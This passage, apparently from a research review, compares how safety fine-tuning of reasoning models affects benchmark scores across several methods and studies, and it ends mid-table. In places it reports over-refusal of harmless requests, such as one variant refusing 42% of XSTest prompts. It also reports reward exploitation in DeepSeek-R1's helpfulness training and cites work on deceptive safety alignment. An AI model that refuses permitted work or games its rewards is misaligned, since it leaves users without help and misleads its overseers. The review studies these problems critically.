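An experiment by Lee and colleagues helps to separate them. They trained Qwen3-0.6B with four methods, all using LoRA. One was on-policy self-distillation, much like OPSA but with a milder refusal instruction, and no such instruction for harmless prompts. Another, ThinkSafe + KL, kept ThinkSafe's fixed responses but trained the model to match the original model's full probability distribution on the harmless ones. The last was GRPO, with eight responses per prompt. Its reward was Llama Guard's estimated probability that the response was safe, plus one point for a correctly formatted trace.

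| Training of Qwen3-0.6B | Reasoning | Safety score (lower is better) | Hours, including data generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 48.2 | – |
| ThinkSafe | 44.0 | 29.7 | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe + KL | 45.5 | 26.4 | 3.45 |
| GRPO | 45.7 | 37.0 | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 45.7 | 28.9 | 37.2 |

ThinkSafe + KL did about as well as on-policy self-distillation in less than a tenth of the time, even though it never trained on the student's current responses. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from matching full probability distributions. However, the comparison covers only one small model, and all the reasoning scores are within 2 points of each other, which could be chance.

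GRPO preserved reasoning ability even though its reward was unrelated to mathematics, but it improved safety the least. A single score for a whole response gives the model much less information than a correction at every token. The reward also didn't measure helpfulness, so a refusal of a harmless request could receive the maximum score.

### Rewarding the trace as well as the answer

A reward based only on the final answer can leave the reasoning trace unsafe. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, tried to fix this with a method called SARA. (They are not the team that made SafeKey.) For a harmful prompt, the reward is

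R = ½ × (safety of trace) × (1 − k/N) + ½ × (safety of answer)

N is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the number before the model first recognises the harm and turns toward refusing. With k = 5, N = 20, a trace safety score of 0.8 and an answer score of 1, R is ½ × 0.8 × 0.75 + ½ = 0.8. A model that reaches a safe answer without ever recognising the harm gets only 0.5. For a harmless prompt, the reward depends on how well the answer avoids an unnecessary refusal.

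The comparison method was RECAP, an earlier form of reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. RECAP also starts some training responses with reasoning that supports the wrong decision, so that the model learns to recover. Zhou and colleagues retrained RECAP on the same 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts as SARA. The last two columns show results on StrongREJECT under a prefilling attack.

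| Model | Training | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Safe answers | Traces that recognise the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | None | 85.4 | 61.0 | 87.9 | 53.4 |
| | STAR-1 | 83.9 | 61.9 | 88.2 | 35.5 |
| | RECAP | 86.1 | 62.3 | 99.4 | 57.8 |
| | SARA | 86.3 | 61.7 | 97.4 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 81.6 | 56.2 | 53.7 | 32.9 |
| | STAR-1 | 82.3 | 59.2 | 47.3 | 32.9 |
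| | RECAP | 81.7 | 55.7 | 99.0 | 70.9 |
| | SARA | 81.3 | 56.6 | 95.9 | 77.0 |

Neither RECAP nor SARA lowered the score on either reasoning test by more than half a point, although the training data contained no mathematics. But SFT on STAR-1 also lowered scores by at most 1.5 points, so the tests show little difference between reinforcement learning and SFT. Neither test includes competition mathematics or coding, where a loss would be easier to see.

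On harder tests, reinforcement learning for safety can reduce reasoning ability. In *SAVeR²*, Sun and colleagues compared their method with several others, including TARS and AlphaAlign, two earlier reinforcement learning methods for safety. They also ran GRPO and the older PPO algorithm with a single reward for a safe response. For DeepSeek's distilled models, they report average scores across AIME 2024, MATH-500, LiveCodeBench, HumanEval and MMLU.

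| Training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 65.5 | 73.4 |
| STAR-1 (SFT) | 43.5 | 61.5 | 68.7 |
| PPO | 44.1 | 62.1 | 72.2 |
| GRPO | 44.2 | 61.8 | 72.5 |
| TARS | 46.0 | 63.5 | 72.6 |
| AlphaAlign | 44.0 | 60.0 | 64.4 |
| SAVeR² | 47.4 | 64.8 | 73.8 |

The uncertainty in the AIME scores alone gives these averages a standard error of nearly 2 points, so most of the gaps could be chance. AlphaAlign's 9-point average loss on the 14B model is too large to be chance, and scores fell on all five tests, including by 16.6 points on MMLU. However, these results come from the developers of a competing method, and AlphaAlign's own developers might have got better ones.

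### Four rewards and mixed data

SAVeR² combines most of the ideas in this field. It starts with a short round of SFT on 100 STAR-1 prompts, which teaches the model to assess a request before it answers. GRPO follows, with GPT-4o scoring each response to a harmful prompt from 0 to 1 on four points:

- Safety reasoning: the trace explicitly identifies the risk.
- Non-maliciousness: neither the trace nor the answer contains harmful content.
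- Consistency: the answer follows from the trace.
- Usefulness: the answer offers safe help along with the refusal.

The reward is the equally weighted sum of the four scores. Another language model writes guidelines for each prompt in advance, such as a list of the harmful details to look for. With these guidelines, GPT-4o's average error against human scores fell from 0.16 to 0.10.

The same training run includes mathematics, coding and general problems with their own rewards, such as those for a correct final answer or code that passes its tests. To choose the data, Sun and colleagues had the model attempt each prompt several times. They dropped the easiest tenth and drew the rest mostly from the middle of the difficulty range. The training did not converge with randomly chosen data.

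### Removing the conflict between two gradients

Mixing the data does not stop a safety update from making reasoning worse. Let g_s be the gradient of the safety loss and g_r the gradient of the reasoning loss, meaning the directions in which each loss rises fastest. Training moves the weights against the gradient, by a step of size η. A step based on g_s alone changes the reasoning loss by approximately

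−η ⟨g_s, g_r⟩

where ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. If it is negative, the gradients conflict and the safety step raises the reasoning loss.

SAVeR² replaces g_s with the closest vector g̃ that does not conflict with g_r. If ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is already zero or positive, g̃ is simply g_s. Otherwise the closest allowed vector lies on the boundary, where ⟨g̃, g_r⟩ = 0. The shortest way to that boundary is parallel to g_r, so g̃ = g_s + λg_r for some number λ. Substituting this into the boundary condition gives

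⟨g_s, g_r⟩ + λ‖g_r‖² = 0, so λ = −⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²

and therefore

g̃ = g_s − ( ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖² ) g_r

Suppose a model has two weights, with safety gradient g_s = (1, −1) and reasoning gradient g_r = (0, 1). Their inner product is −1 and ‖g_r‖² is 1, so the projected safety gradient is g̃ = (1, −1) + (0, 1) = (1, 0). The projection removes the part of the safety gradient that opposes the reasoning gradient and keeps the rest. The next table shows, to first order, how a step of size 0.1 changes each loss.

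| Step based on | Direction | Change in safety loss | Change in reasoning loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gradient | (1, −1) | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Projected safety gradient | (1, 0) | −0.1 | 0 |
| Safety + reasoning gradients | (1, 0) | −0.1 | 0 |
| Projected safety + reasoning gradients | (1, 1) | 0 | −0.1 |

The last row is the update SAVeR² would make if both gradients had equal weight. In this example, the update improves reasoning but not safety, because the projection only keeps the safety gradient from harming reasoning, not the reverse. Simply adding the two gradients would have improved safety without harming reasoning.

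Sun and colleagues recognise that when the safety and reasoning gradients conflict severely, the projection can remove much of the safety gradient. They therefore sample more reasoning problems than they need and keep those whose gradients conflict least with the safety gradient, so that the projection removes less of it.

### Has SAVeR² eliminated the tax?

The paper describes its method as "effectively eliminating the safety tax". Safety did improve greatly. For the 7B model, the average over eight safety measures rose from 44.0 to 92.8. The next table breaks down the reasoning averages above by test.

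| Test | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.0 → 33.3 | 56.7 → 56.7 | 66.7 → 70.0 |
| MATH-500 | 79.8 → 77.8 | 92.8 → 93.1 | 94.0 → 93.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.3 → 13.9 | 39.8 → 33.7 | 50.0 → 51.2 |
| HumanEval | 65.2 → 72.0 | 89.6 → 90.2 | 88.4 → 90.2 |
| MMLU | 41.4 → 40.0 | 48.6 → 50.4 | 67.7 → 64.6 |
| Average | 45.94 → 47.39 | 65.50 → 64.82 | 73.35 → 73.84 |

By the paper's definition, the 7B model has a tax of 0.68 points on the average and 6.03 points on LiveCodeBench, where it solved 56 of 166 problems instead of 66. The average could easily have moved that much by chance. The LiveCodeBench drop is larger but also not statistically significant, and the original score may have been lucky. The warm-up used 100 examples once, in batches of 128, so it was a single small update, yet the 7B model solved only 58 problems after it.

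The changes in MMLU scores are harder to dismiss as noise. The test has about 14,000 questions, so if the team used all of them, the standard error is around 0.4 points, well below the 14B model's loss of 3.1 points and the 7B model's gain of 1.8 points. Because the two scores moved in opposite directions, the cause may be something like answer format rather than a steady loss of knowledge.

Sun and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 for 500 steps on 1,024 Huawei Ascend processors. On Beyond Safe Answers, a benchmark that checks reasoning traces as well as answers, the share of correct risk analyses in the traces rose from 38.0% to 73.0%, and the share of safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%. MMLU fell from 86.63% to 85.29%, a small loss that is probably not due to chance. The paper reports no scores for this model in mathematics or coding, the skills in dispute,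 so it is unclear whether the training weakened them.

Results on other models and tests are more reassuring. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score on MATH-500 fell from 95.4% to 95.0%. The 7B model lost less than half a point on GDPval and ProfBench, two tests of professional work.

Sun and colleagues trained two versions of the 7B model, one with harmless prompts that sound alarming and one without. The version trained without these prompts refused 42% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 10% for the version trained with them. The WildJailbreak score in the main safety table matches the version trained without them, so the reasoning scores seem to belong to a model that refuses many harmless requests. The more usable version may have different reasoning scores.

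### Which parts of the method matter

The team tested each part of SAVeR² by removing one part at a time when training the 7B model. BSA is the combined score on Beyond Safe Answers.

| Removed | Safe, StrongREJECT | Safe, WildJailbreak | BSA | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.6 | 98.4 | 78.0 | 93.1 | 33.7 |
| Safety-reasoning reward | 93.7 | 89.6 | 52.1 | 92.2 | 34.9 |
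| Non-maliciousness reward | 78.2 | 66.4 | 46.1 | 90.6 | 34.3 |
| Consistency reward | 92.8 | 93.2 | 47.9 | 91.8 | 30.1 |
| Reasoning problems | 98.3 | 99.2 | 61.9 | 90.6 | 30.1 |
| Gradient projection | 98.9 | 97.2 | 68.7 | 90.6 | 32.5 |

All three safety rewards clearly contribute to safety. The evidence that the projection helps is weaker. Removing it lowered MATH-500 by 2.5 points, which is about the smallest significant difference, and LiveCodeBench by two problems. Removing the non-maliciousness reward lowered MATH-500 by just as much, although that reward has nothing to do with mathematics. Ordinary variation between training runs could therefore explain the projection's whole effect.

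The model in that row was trained with neither protection, because without reasoning problems there is no reasoning gradient to project against. On-policy training on safety data alone significantly reduced the number of LiveCodeBench problems it solved, from 66 before any safety training to 50.

### What a first-order guarantee leaves out

Sun and colleagues prove an upper limit on the tax after T steps:

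tax ≤ (L/2) × Σ ηₜ² ‖g̃ₜ + βg_r,ₜ‖²

Here β is the weight of the reasoning gradient, and L measures how quickly that gradient can change as the weights move. The projection removes the first-order change in the reasoning loss, and the formula limits the remaining change, which may not be zero. Suppose the reasoning loss in the two-weight example is 5x² + y, and training starts at (0, 0). The gradient there is (0, 1), as before, and the projected safety step moves the weights to (−0.1, 0). The reasoning loss doesn't change to first order, but it rises from 0 to 0.05 because it curves upward in x. This equals the formula's limit with L = 10. Small steps keep this effect small, but nobody has measured L for these models, so the formula can't be used to calculate a limit in percentage points.

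The proof also assumes that g_r is the true gradient of the reasoning loss, but the algorithm estimates it from a few problems at each step, with four answers to each. A batch of mostly mathematics problems may show no conflict even when the safety step harms coding. The LiveCodeBench problems are not in the training data, so the guarantee covers them only if their gradients resemble those of the training problems.

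Keeping the least conflicting problems widens this gap. Suppose the safety gradient is (1, −1) and the algorithm can choose between a problem with gradient (0, 1), which conflicts, and one with gradient (1, 0), which doesn't. It keeps the second problem, finds no conflict and leaves the safety gradient unchanged, so the update makes the model worse at the first problem.

Skills that the model has already mastered also get little protection. GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every answer is right, so such problems add almost nothing to g_r. A safety update could damage a mastered skill, and no conflict would appear until the model started to make mistakes. The proof therefore can't rule out that SAVeR² did lasting harm to the 7B model's coding, though it doesn't follow that it did. Only the test scores can show whether it did.

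### Keeping refusals during reasoning training

Much of the need for safety fine-tuning comes from reasoning training, which weakens refusals. If developers could prevent this, models would need less safety fine-tuning and might lose less reasoning ability. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned chat models on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. The harmful-answer rate rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.3% to 25.3% in Qwen2.5-7B.

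They then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. After reasoning training, one still separated harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy, but another could no longer predict whether the model would refuse. The models apparently still recognised harm but no longer acted on it, which agrees with what Yong and Bach found by asking models directly.

The proposed remedy uses a safety direction S, the average difference between a model's activations after a refusal and after a compliant answer to the same 520 harmful prompts. For activations h in a given layer, reasoning training moves the model along this direction by

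d = (h after training − h before training) · S

The safety-direction penalty adds the square of d to the training loss, at first only in the layers where training most changes the response to harmful prompts. If the shift reappears in other layers, the researchers extend the penalty to those. The pairs that define S are the only safety examples the method needs. Zhu and colleagues report that it restored safety in both models and preserved their scores on reasoning tests.

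It isn't clear how widely this applies, because safety fell while reasoning held up only in these two models. The same pattern did not appear in two training runs at 14 billion parameters, in one model each from Google's Gemma and Mistral's Ministral families, or in Qwen2.5-3B with a different mathematics dataset. In some of these cases, reasoning got worse.

The reasoning training was also weak. Without the penalty, it raised the 7B model's AIME 2024 score only from 10.4% to 10.8%, and the 3B model's from 4.2% to 5.8%. A penalty that preserves such small gains might still hinder training that adds 20 or 30 points, because the weights would have to change much more. The most important experiment for the safety tax would be to apply the penalty while training a strong reasoning model, then measure how much safety fine-tuning the model still needs.

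## What developers report about released models

The losses in reasoning ability measured in laboratory experiments may not occur in released models, because developers usually mix safety examples with other data and use far more computing power. Reports on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 contain some evidence, but only the Olmo 3 report compares reasoning test scores with and without safety data.

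### Refusals in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's last training stage for R1 mixed reasoning problems with general and safety prompts. DeepSeek scored helpfulness only on the final answer, to interfere less with the reasoning, but scored harmlessness on the reasoning trace as well. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the reinforcement learning data included about 80,000 reasoning problems, 66,000 general questions and 12,000 questions on harmlessness, so safety made up roughly 8%.

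The January 2025 version of the DeepSeek-R1 report makes one comparison with and without safety training. DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.7% on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and the report says it could have scored over 70% without safety training, which made it refuse "certain queries". On the English version, DeepSeek-R1 did better than the chat model DeepSeek-V3 (30.1% against 24.9%), so the refusals may mainly affect questions in Chinese.

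A loss of more than 6 points is substantial, but the test measures knowledge of facts and the model lost points by declining to answer, so this isn't a safety tax in the sense used here. It still shows that over-refusal can persist through a developer's full pipeline, even when most of the training data has nothing to do with safety. The report gives no mathematics or coding scores for the model without safety training. A revised version keeps the 63.7% in its results table but drops the explanation from the discussion, so readers could easily miss that safety training had lowered the score.

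Comparing scores from before and after this last stage wouldn't isolate the effect of safety training, because other rewards can also harm reasoning. In one run, the model's helpfulness reward kept rising while its scores on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. DeepSeek attributes this to the model exploiting flaws in the reward. In a test on R1-7B, a reward for keeping the reasoning trace in one language slightly lowered coding scores.

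DeepSeek-R1 also didn't become especially safe. On 1,120 of DeepSeek's own test questions, it gave unsafe responses 25.2% of the time, compared with 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3. The company's online service adds a filter, which looks for risky keywords and has DeepSeek-V3 review the conversations it flags. With the filter, the unsafe share fell to 8.5%, but the share of refusals rose from 5.6% to 27.3%. A filter can't weaken a model's reasoning, because it doesn't change the weights. If a developer relies on one and trains the model only lightly for safety, good mathematics scores are weak evidence about what stronger safety training would cost. (Sun and colleagues later gave the full model more safety training, but they didn't report mathematics or coding scores either.)

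The distilled models in most of the laboratory experiments, such as R1-7B, never went through this last stage. DeepSeek made them with SFT alone.

### A small decline in Qwen3

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for Qwen3-32B after three stages of training. The stages were, in order, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, SFT that taught the model to answer without a reasoning trace on request, and reinforcement learning on more than 20 general tasks. The scores below are for answers with a trace.

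| Test | After reasoning training | After SFT | After general training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| ToolUse (in-house test) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |

The declines in mathematics and coding are small. AIME scores fell by 2.4 points in total, which is less than one problem, and LiveCodeBench scores fell by 2.7. Either decline could easily be chance, but scores fell at both stages on three of the first four tests. If the training had no effect, a test's three scores would be in falling order one time in six. The chance of this happening on at least three of four tests is about 1 in 60, assuming that their errors are independent. So there was probably a slight but real decline.

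It is much less clear that safety training caused the decline. The report lists five goals for the general stage: following instructions, correct formatting, human preferences, tool use and specialised tasks. The preference scores may have rewarded some refusals, but the report describes the preference goal in terms of helpfulness, engagement and style. Yang and colleagues suspect that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's ability to solve hard problems, which they accepted to make it more versatile. If they are right, the decline was an alignment tax, like the losses in older chat models, and not specifically a safety tax. The developers also don't seem to have trained Qwen3-32B very hard to refuse, since it still answered about a quarter of harmful requests in tests by Lee and colleagues.

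In the SFT stage, the Qwen team tried to protect the model's reasoning by having it write its own solutions to earlier training problems, much as ThinkSafe does with harmless prompts. They mixed these solutions with answers that had empty traces. In the revised study by Zhang, Loye and colleagues, refusals with empty traces had greatly reduced reasoning scores, whereas Qwen3-32B lost only 1.9 points on AIME. The self-written solutions may have helped, and so may the flags that the team put in many prompts to tell the model whether to reason. A harmful request carries no such flag, so a model that refuses without a trace has to learn for itself when to skip the reasoning.

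### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) describes the safety training of the company's o-series reasoning models. OpenAI teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. STAR-1 later used a similar idea on a much smaller scale.

The abstract of the accompanying paper, *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), reports that the method "pushes the Pareto frontier" between resisting jailbreaks and avoiding over-refusal, and that it improves generalisation to situations unlike those in training. None of these results measures accuracy in mathematics, science or coding, so they do not show whether the method carries a safety tax.

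DeepSeek's report lists a score of 79.2% on AIME 2024 for o1, almost the same as DeepSeek-R1's 79.8%. So a model can go through this kind of safety training and still be among the best reasoners of its time. But the score doesn't show whether the training affected o1's reasoning, because o1 might have scored 79% or 85% without it.

### Olmo 3 with and without safety data

The Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 models along with their training data and intermediate versions. The reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Safety prompts made up about 4% of the 2.27 million SFT examples for the 7B model and 6% of the 200,000 DPO prompts.

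In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) ran smaller experiments on a version of the older OLMo 2 to choose the SFT data. They trained it on 100,000 reasoning examples, then repeated the training, each time adding up to 100,000 examples of one other kind. One of these kinds was the safety data. The table shows six of the nine tests.

| Training data | MATH | GPQA | HumanEval | MBPP | IFEval | AlpacaEval (chat) |
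|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning examples only | 74.6 | 31.0 | 35.4 | 34.7 | 35.7 | 19.0 |
| + safety | 74.2 | 30.1 | 31.7 | 33.1 | 40.9 | 33.0 |
| + multilingual | 74.0 | 33.9 | 30.5 | 36.0 | 39.6 | 30.2 |
| + chat | 74.0 | 31.7 | 28.7 | 38.4 | 48.8 | 38.5 |
| + precise instructions | 74.5 | 31.3 | 25.0 | 33.9 | 70.4 | 34.2 |

Safety data raised the average over all nine tests from 39.2 to 40.9, mainly through large gains in chat and instruction following. But the average on the four mathematics, science and coding tests fell by about 1.7 points. More than half of that drop comes from HumanEval, where the model solved 52 of the 164 problems instead of 58, a difference that could easily be noise.

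The other three additions had nothing to do with harm, which makes them a useful comparison. All three lowered the HumanEval score by more than the safety data did. The average loss on the four tests was 2.8 points with the data on precise instructions, and less than a point with the chat or multilingual data. So the safety data did not seem especially damaging. Any loss in coding may come from training on anything other than reasoning problems.

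The experiment is a limited test of the safety tax. The model learned to reason and to refuse at the same time, and it was much weaker than the final Olmo 3 models. The table also has no safety score, so we can't tell how much the added data improved safety. But if the team used all its safety examples, those examples made up nearly half of the training data, compared with 4% in the final mix, where any harm to reasoning would probably be smaller.

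Another of the team's findings suggests that part of the loss in laboratory experiments may have little to do with safety. After SFT, they trained Olmo 3 Think further on reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B, a strong model, and report that this "outright hurts" performance. They think the model had little left to learn by imitation. Few studies of the safety tax include a control trained on harmless text from the same source as the safety data, which would show how much of the loss comes from the extra SFT itself.

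### Safety and reasoning across Olmo 3's stages

In the final 7B model, safety and reasoning mostly improved together. The scores are averages over three runs, and a higher safety score is better.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
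| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

Gains from the rest of the training could have hidden a small loss in reasoning ability from safety data, so the results don't rule out such a loss. The later stages were mainly meant to improve reasoning. DPO trained the model to prefer responses from Qwen3-32B over those from the far weaker Qwen3-0.6B. The reinforcement learning covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate category for safety.

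In an outside audit, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) found that DPO made Olmo 3 Think less safe, although the developers' own safety score had risen. They tested the released 7B versions on two sets of harmful requests. From SFT to the final model, the share of unsafe answers fell from 8.9% to 7.6% on SORRY-Bench but rose from 13.8% to 15.3% on AILuminate. The developers and auditors used different tests and judges, which may explain the disagreement.

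Training without safety data can also change a model's safety greatly. The Allen Institute made another set of models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, using a different kind of task for each. On SORRY-Bench, the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of requests. The rate was 10.3% after training on following instructions and 55.7% after training on general tasks. Latif and colleagues therefore warn against attributing differences between released versions to one kind of training, and the same caution applies to the versions' reasoning scores.

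### The missing comparison

Olmo 3 Think has no version from just before safety fine-tuning, because the safety examples were mixed into the data it learned to reason from. The closest substitute would be a second model trained from the same base in the same way, but with other examples in place of the safety data. Ettinger and colleagues came close to this in their small experiment, but their table of results for the final 7B model does not include such a comparison.

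Comparing a safe model with a less safe one from another developer doesn't isolate the effect of safety training on reasoning. OpenThinker3-7B shares much of its mathematics data with Olmo 3 Think. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, it scored 94.5% on MATH and 68.0% on LiveCodeBench, almost exactly the same as the 7B Olmo model after SFT, but its safety score was only 31.6, compared with Olmo's 65.8. However, the two were built on different base models, and the Olmo team used a broader set of training data. Those differences could have raised Olmo's reasoning scores enough to hide a loss from safety training.

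Developers also choose which results to publish. A developer that found a safety dataset caused a large loss in reasoning ability would probably change the data before release, and might never report the failed version. Published scores are therefore likely to show smaller losses than developers see during development. They can still be a fair measure of the released models, but they are a poor guide to what happens when safety training goes wrong.

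Repeating the last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training without the 12,000 harmlessness questions, then comparing mathematics and coding scores, would directly measure the safety tax in a full-scale reasoning model. This need not be very expensive. *DeepSeek-R1* puts the cost of training the model at $82,000 in rented processor time, excluding its base model, the earlier R1-Zero and the creation of the SFT data, and repeating only the last stage would cost less.

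## The same models and datasets measured by different teams

Several papers train the same models on the same safety datasets, usually as baselines for a new method. The drops in reasoning scores they report often differ by several points. Even before safety fine-tuning, different papers' scores for the same model on the same test can be 50 points apart, so part of a reported safety tax may come from the testing rather than the training.

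### STAR-1 in four papers

The table shows average reasoning accuracy before and after training on STAR-1, the thousand examples whose traces cite a safety policy. The figures in the first column of results come from *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Each team averaged a different set of tests, so only the change within each cell can be compared across teams. R1-1.5B is the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and so on.

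| Target model | Xie and colleagues | Wang, Tu and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Full, 5e-5, 5 epochs | Full, 1e-5, 5 epochs | LoRA, 1e-5, 5 epochs | SFT |
| s1.1-7B | 57.8 → 40.7 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | – | – | 44.95 → 41.69 | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | – | – | 64.87 → 65.02 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | – | – | 74.47 → 74.62 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | – | – | 76.08 → 78.59 | – |
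| R1-1.5B | – | 44.2 → 43.0 | 53.77 → 52.20 | 45.94 → 43.45 |
| R1-7B | – | 60.4 → 57.4 | 69.18 → 68.19 | 65.50 → 61.46 |
| R1-8B | – | 56.3 → 55.2 | 67.68 → 64.51 | – |
| R1-14B | – | 70.2 → 68.8 | – | 73.35 → 68.70 |
| R1-32B | – | 74.8 → 76.1 | – | – |

s1.1-7B lost 17 points, more than three times the next largest loss. The starting model could explain this, but so could the learning rate, which was five times as high as in the two neighbouring columns. Zhang, Loye and colleagues found that R1-7B also got markedly worse when trained at a learning rate of 5e-5, though with different safety data.

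The DeepSeek models lost accuracy in 10 of the 11 comparisons, by 2.0 points on average. Wang, Tu and colleagues could not distinguish their average loss of 1.1 points from zero, but with the other teams' results added, a small real loss seems likely. The evidence is weaker than 11 independent results would be, because the teams tested the same models on overlapping problems. In the SARA experiments by Zhou and colleagues, however, R1-14B scored slightly higher on both reasoning tests after training on STAR-1.

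The same training examples also improved safety by different amounts. In tests by Lee and colleagues, STAR-1 lowered R1-7B's harmful-answer rate on StrongREJECT from 63.6% to 47.9%. In tests by Sun and colleagues, STAR-1 lowered it from 47.9% to 1.0%. The 1-point reasoning loss in Lee's tests therefore came with a much smaller safety gain than the 4-point loss in Sun's. If Sun's team used full fine-tuning, as in the original recipe, Lee's team's use of LoRA could explain both the smaller loss and the smaller gain.

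### DirectRefusal

With DirectRefusal, the dataset of six-word traces, the results divide mainly by training method.

| Target model | Team | Training | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | Huang and colleagues | Full, 5e-5, 5 epochs | 63.4 | 32.5 | −30.9 |
| s1.1-32B | Xie and colleagues | Full, 5e-5, 5 epochs | 68.4 | 47.0 | −21.4 |
| s1.1-7B | Xie and colleagues | Full, 5e-5, 5 epochs | 57.8 | 18.5 | −39.3 |
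| s1.1-7B | Xie and colleagues | QLoRA, 1e-5, 15 epochs | 57.8 | 58.0 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Lee and colleagues | LoRA, 5 epochs | 45.0 | 40.6 | −4.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Lee and colleagues | LoRA, 5 epochs | 64.9 | 64.0 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Lee and colleagues | LoRA, 5 epochs | 74.5 | 74.3 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Lee and colleagues | LoRA, 5 epochs | 76.1 | 78.0 | +1.9 |
| R1-1.5B | Lee and colleagues | LoRA, 5 epochs | 53.8 | 52.9 | −0.9 |
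| R1-7B | Lee and colleagues | LoRA, 5 epochs | 69.2 | 67.6 | −1.5 |
| R1-8B | Lee and colleagues | LoRA, 5 epochs | 67.7 | 62.9 | −4.7 |

Xue and Mirzasoleiman found the same division within single models, so training method is a good explanation for much of the gap.

LoRA's small reasoning losses are less impressive where the training barely made the model safer. For the three DeepSeek models in the table, the average harmful-answer rate fell by 0.5 points at 1.5B, 12.5 at 7B and 30.1 at 8B, and the reasoning loss grew in the same order. But Qwen3-1.7B's harmful-answer rate fell by 20 points with a reasoning loss of only 0.9, so better safety doesn't always come with a large reasoning loss.

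The learning rate and the source of the prompts are uncertain for the LoRA runs on DirectRefusal. Lee and colleagues give a base learning rate of 1e-5 but also say that they kept every baseline's original settings, which for DirectRefusal would mean 5e-5. The two statements agree for STAR-1 and SafeChain, whose original rate was 1e-5. Lee and colleagues also list WildJailbreak as the source of the DirectRefusal prompts, whereas Huang and colleagues took theirs from BeaverTails, so the two teams may have used different datasets under the same name.

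### SafeChain with LoRA and with full fine-tuning

SafeChain allows a closer comparison of the two training methods. Lee and colleagues used LoRA, and *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, the OPSA paper, used full fine-tuning. Both teams trained on all 40,000 examples at a learning rate of 1e-5 for three epochs, one more than Jiang and colleagues used. Both papers include five of the same models and three of the same reasoning tests, GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA. The table shows the average score across these tests.

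| Target model | LoRA | Change | Full fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 56.5 → 51.6 | −4.8 | 59.9 → 48.9 | −11.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.6 → 69.7 | −1.9 | 73.5 → 67.3 | −6.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.7 → 81.6 | +4.9 | 83.8 → 82.0 | −1.7 |
| R1-1.5B | 64.6 → 63.3 | −1.3 | 67.8 → 65.2 | −2.6 |
| R1-8B | 74.4 → 71.5 | −2.9 | 74.1 → 71.0 | −3.1 |
| Average | 68.8 → 67.6 | −1.2 | 71.8 → 66.9 | −4.9 |

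The trained models had almost the same average, 67.6 and 66.9. Full fine-tuning appears to lower the average by 3.7 points more, but 3.1 points of that difference existed before training.

If the OPSA team's tests scored every model about 3 points higher than Lee's did, full fine-tuning did more damage than LoRA. But if Lee's team undercounted correct answers mainly from the models without safety fine-tuning, most of LoRA's advantage disappears.

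This problem doesn't affect R1-8B, because its two starting scores differ by no more than half a point. After training on SafeChain, it lost about 3 points with either LoRA or full fine-tuning. After training on ThinkSafe's self-written examples, it lost only 0.6 points with LoRA, compared with 2.9 with full fine-tuning, but its average harmful-answer rate was higher with LoRA, at 25% compared with 10%.

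Lee's team also trained with batches of 8 examples and the OPSA team with batches of 64, so Lee's LoRA models received eight times as many updates. The OPSA team tested reasoning on the epoch with the best safety score, which may not have been the last.

### Different scores for the same starting model

The next table compares scores from before any safety fine-tuning.

| Model and test | Jiang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | OPSA paper | Sun and colleagues |
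|---|---|---|---|---|
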